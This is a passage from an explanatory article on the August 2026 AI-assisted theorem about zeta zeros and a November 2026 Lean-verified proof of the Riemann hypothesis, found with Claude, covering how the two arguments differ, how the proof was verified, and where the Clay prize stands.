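
over pairs of whole numbers. It also has a functional equation, and this example has zeros off the line too.

Alpöge and Furman write in their introduction that the inputs to their proof hold for both kinds of function. But they report in their appendix that in tests the method certified too few zeros on the line for these functions, because the functions' coefficients grow too fast for the prime calculation. Taken literally, the two statements conflict, since the prime calculation is one of the inputs.

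They agree if the introduction refers only to the zero side. The functional equation still pairs each off-line zero with its mirror image, so the trace and the limit on positive eigenvalues carry over, but the value $\frac43N$ for the sum of squares does not. For zeta, the coefficients $\Lambda(n)$ in the explicit formula never exceed $\log n$, and $\Lambda(6)$ is 0. For the Davenport–Heilbronn function, the coefficient at $n = 6$ is about 1.94, and later coefficients are sometimes larger than a fixed positive power of $n$. If they grew more slowly than every power of $n$, the series for $f'/f$ would converge wherever the real part is greater than 1, and the function could not have the zeros it has there. The Montgomery–Vaughan inequality still applies, but with such large coefficients its bound is too weak to be useful.

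These functions therefore don't show that the complete method works equally well when the Riemann hypothesis fails. A direct calculation shows the limitation better. At $T = 10^{100}$, $N$ is about $3.6\times10^{101}$, and an isolated pair of simple zeros with real parts 0.7 and 0.3 adds about $1.1\times10^{36}$ to the sum of squares. Each pair would contribute 2 to the trace, as two zeros on the line do. If there were $10^{60}$ such pairs, well separated, they would raise the sum of squares by only about 0.0003% of $N$, which is far less than the theorem's error term allows.

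In general, about $T^{0.6}$ pairs at this distance from the line could lie between $T$ and $2T$ without changing either quantity by a fixed proportion of $N$. The method therefore can't rule out infinitely many off-line zeros, as long as their share of all zeros tends to 0. Calculating more moments would raise the proven proportion, at best to 100% in the limit, but even 100% would allow exceptions this sparse. Alpöge and Furman accordingly state that this mechanism can't prove the Riemann hypothesis, even if all the moments are as predicted.

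## What the result means for the Riemann hypothesis and the $1 million prize

Suppose that $\sqrt T$ of the zeros up to height $T$ were off the critical line. At a height of $10^{12}$, that would be one million zeros out of about 3.9 trillion. At $10^{100}$, it would be $10^{50}$ zeros, but only about one zero in $3.6\times10^{51}$. The Riemann hypothesis would have infinitely many counterexamples, even though 100% of the zeros would be on the line in the limit.

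For estimates of how many primes there are, any zeros off the critical line would matter more than the proportion on it. At $x = 10^{20}$, leaving constants aside, a single pair with real parts 0.7 and 0.3 would produce errors of about $10^{14}$ in Gauss's estimate, whereas the Riemann hypothesis limits the error to about $4.6\times10^{11}$. The August theorem didn't improve any of these estimates, because a theorem about proportions can't exclude any particular pair.

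Harald Bohr and Edmund Landau left a similar gap in 1914, when they proved that, in the limit, 100% of the zeros lie within any fixed distance of the critical line, however small. The hypothesis was still open 112 years later.

### What the prize requires

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers one million dollars for a solution to each of the seven problems it announced in 2000. Under its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), only a complete solution to the problem in the official description is eligible, so answering a closely related question doesn't count. Bombieri's official description of the Riemann hypothesis concerns every nontrivial zero. The August theorem therefore isn't eligible, and a bound of 100% wouldn't have been either.

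A complete solution has to pass several more stages:

1. A refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute, or another outlet that the institute approves, publishes it.
2. It survives at least two years of scrutiny after publication and gains general acceptance among mathematicians.
3. The institute decides whether it merits detailed consideration. If so, a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area, examines it.
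4. The institute decides whether to award the prize, and to whom.

A disproof could also have qualified for the prize, because the institute evaluates a proposed counterexample in the same way as a proof. The August method could in principle have led to a disproof, because a negative eigenvalue can reveal a pair of zeros off the critical line. However, the agent E2 found no negative eigenvalues in the matrices it computed.

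### What experts expected in August

Anthropic wrote in August that it didn't expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. Maynard told Scientific American that even on a very optimistic view there was "no pathway" from these approaches to the hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology saw the theorem as further evidence that AI can do interesting mathematical research, not just solve specific problems that people give it.

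Anthropic and Maynard were judging the method, and the later proof gives no reason to revise their view. Scientific American also wrote that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That was a fair comment on the theorem, but it would have been a poor guide to how long the hypothesis would stay open, since the proof came just over three months later.

### The proof of 20 November

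On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no accompanying paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The announcement followed Anthropic's record-breaking initial public offering, and Alpöge called the timing "horrible", according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026).

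The human contribution was much larger than in August, when Sumner supplied encouragement and requests but almost no mathematics. Alpöge is a number theorist, and according to Torres's summary of Quanta Magazine's account, he guided Claude through months of repeated work.

The code proves that every nontrivial zero of zeta has real part $\frac12$. It also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions: for every Dirichlet character $\chi$, every zero of $L(s,\chi)$ with real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part $\frac12$. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows the two short files that contain these statements and the final step of their proof. The other 175,185 files support them.

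The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that both the statement and the proof are correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks, which follow questions that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had posed on 12 November for any AI-generated Lean proof:

- The statement of the hypothesis is part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory have vetted it.
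- Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same raw proof file.
- Two independent tools compared the proved theorem with a separate file that contains only Mathlib's statement, and found that they match.
- Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the raw proof.

Two of the checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. This addresses the worry that a flaw in Lean's logic might have let an error through. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records a separate check at the University of Waterloo, which found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, as does the August theorem.

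On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. It proves the same statements, and six checkers accepted it.

These checks leave no reasonable doubt that the hypothesis is true, but they don't explain why. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to the zeta case with the help of several AI models. It deduces the hypothesis from one main inequality about a weighted sum over prime powers, and reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements. The guide doesn't prove any of the thirteen outright, and it takes some of its inputs from the Lean code.

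A readable proof can still contain errors. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. About eight hours later, he added that several people using AI models had reported problems in it.

### How the November argument differs

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into three stages. They concern sums over prime powers such as

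$$C(y) = \sum_{n\le y}\Lambda(n)\left(\frac yn - 1\right) - y\log y + (1+\gamma_E)\,y,$$

where $\gamma_E = 0.5772\ldots$ is Euler's constant. The last two terms cancel the smooth growth of the sum. The zeros account for nearly everything else:

$$C(y) - \log 2\pi \approx \sum_\rho \frac{m_\rho\,y^\rho}{\rho(1-\rho)}.$$

The error is a tiny contribution from the trivial zeros. If every nontrivial zero is on the critical line, then $\rho(1-\rho) = |\rho|^2$, and the terms add up to at most $0.0462\sqrt y$ in absolute value. At $y = 10$, $C(y)$ is about 1.861 and $\log2\pi$ is about 1.838, so the difference is about 0.023, well below the limit of 0.146. A zero with real part 0.7 would contribute an oscillating term whose size grows like $y^{0.7}$ and eventually exceeds any multiple of $\sqrt y$.

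The proof reverses this reasoning. Its first stage combines such sums, with positive weights, over families connected with a Dirichlet character. For every small $\varepsilon > 0$, it shows that the combination is at most $x^{1/2+9\varepsilon}$ for every $x$ in certain ranges from $Y$ to $Y^{3/2}$, where $Y$ can be as large as one likes.

The second stage shows that a zero to the right of the critical line would break this limit. An upper limit is enough because the wave from such a zero swings both up and down. The weights are positive, so they can't cancel the wave. Since $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small, there are no zeros to the right of the line. In the third stage, the functional equation rules out zeros to the left as well, since each would have a mirror image on the right.

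The first stage, which is the hard one, adapts an idea that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove some cases of an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis, in which polynomials over a finite field replace the whole numbers. Stepanov counted the points on a curve by constructing an auxiliary function that vanishes to high order at each of them. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to vanishing to high order, so the November proof imitates it with long chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another on a different group. For a sum of length $x$, the chain has about $\sqrt x$ links.

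None of the three stages counts zeros or eigenvalues. The August proof uses the trace and the sum of squares, which are totals over about $N$ zeros, and a sparse set of pairs of zeros off the critical line can go undetected in such totals. The November proof bounds a sum at every point of a range, and even one such pair would eventually violate that bound.

The two proofs also need very different amounts of number theory. The number theory theorems used in the August proof date from 1974 or earlier, although the argument builds on Bombieri's 2000 paper and on recent work by Aryan and by Baluyot and colleagues. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the November argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

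### Where the prize stands

The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't awarded the prize. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, calls the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but describes the "required state of rigorous human understanding" as still to come. The institute acknowledges that formal verification was far less developed when it wrote its rules, but maintains that the principles behind them remain valid and concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding.

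The Lean checks settle whether the proof is correct, but it may be harder to judge whether mathematicians have accepted it. Quanta's reporter expected them to accept the proof before anyone understood it, whereas the institute holds that acceptance comes from understanding. If the institute keeps that view, an unreadable proof won't be enough, however many programs have checked it.

The two-year wait starts only when a qualifying outlet publishes the solution. The Clay Mathematics Institute can relax its conditions for outlets if experts advise it that a published solution is likely to be correct. Even if it accepted the Lean release as the publication, the wait would last until 20 November 2028.

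The rules allow the institute to divide a prize among several people and to include someone whose earlier work was crucial to the solution. They refer to recipients as persons and don't mention AI systems.

### What is left of the August theorem

Now that the hypothesis is proved, the August theorem adds information only about the multiplicity of zeta's zeros, not their location. It shows that at least 67.25% of the zeros are simple and at least 83.62% are distinct. The November proof doesn't imply either bound by itself, because a double zero on the critical line is consistent with the hypothesis.

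The theorem also removes the assumption from every result that assumed the Riemann hypothesis, and some of those results give better bounds. Montgomery and Taylor's argument from the 1970s now proves unconditionally that at least 67.25% of the zeros are simple. Lamzouri lists two stronger results. Conrey, Ghosh and Gonek proved that at least 19/27 of the zeros, or 70.37%, are simple and that at least 84.56% are distinct. They assumed the Riemann hypothesis and the generalized Lindelöf hypothesis, which limits how fast L-functions can grow along the critical line. Bui and Heath-Brown later obtained 19/27 from the Riemann hypothesis alone. The generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions implies the Lindelöf hypothesis for them, so all these bounds now hold unconditionally.

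The figure for distinct zeros follows from the one for simple zeros by a short calculation. For every whole number $m \ge 1$,

$$1 \ge \frac{5m-m^2}{6} + \frac13\,[m=1],$$

where the last term is $\frac13$ for a simple zero and 0 otherwise. The two sides are equal for $m = 1$, 2 and 3. With every zero on the line, the squares $m^2$ add up to the number $D$ of coinciding pairs, which Montgomery showed is at most $\frac43N$ in the limit. Adding up the inequality over the distinct zeros gives

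$$N_d \ge \frac{5N - \frac43N}{6} + \frac13\cdot\frac{19}{27}N = 0.8456\ldots N.$$

In the example with 600 zeros, at least 423 are now known to be simple and at least 508 distinct. The August argument with the flat window guaranteed 400 simple zeros and 500 distinct ones.

The August paper's other bounds, for the derivative $\xi'$ and for averages over L-functions, have also been superseded. Chirre, Gonçalves and de Laat had proved stronger ones by assuming the hypotheses that the November proof establishes.

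| Proportion of zeros | August 2026 | Earlier bound that assumed a hypothesis now proved |
|---|---|---|
| Simple zeros of zeta | 67.25% | 70.37% (Bui and Heath-Brown) |
| Distinct zeros of zeta | 83.62% | 84.56% (Conrey, Ghosh and Gonek) |
| Simple zeros of $\xi'$ | 86.9% | 88.25% (Chirre, Gonçalves and de Laat) |
| Simple zeros of Dirichlet L-functions, on average | 81.1% | 93.5% (Chirre, Gonçalves and de Laat, with different weights) |

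Xu's bounds of 71.27% for simple zeros of zeta and 85.36% for distinct ones, which also assume the hypothesis, are higher still.

Knowing that no pairs of zeros lie off the critical line doesn't strengthen the August inequality itself, because the arrangement of 400 simple zeros and 100 double zeros, all on the line, already meets its bound exactly.

The August theorem still shows that at least 67.25% of the zeros of a single Dirichlet character's L-function are simple, although their position on the line is no longer in question. Its proof doesn't depend on the November proof of the hypothesis, and it is short enough for a person to follow from beginning to end, which nobody can yet do with the November proof.
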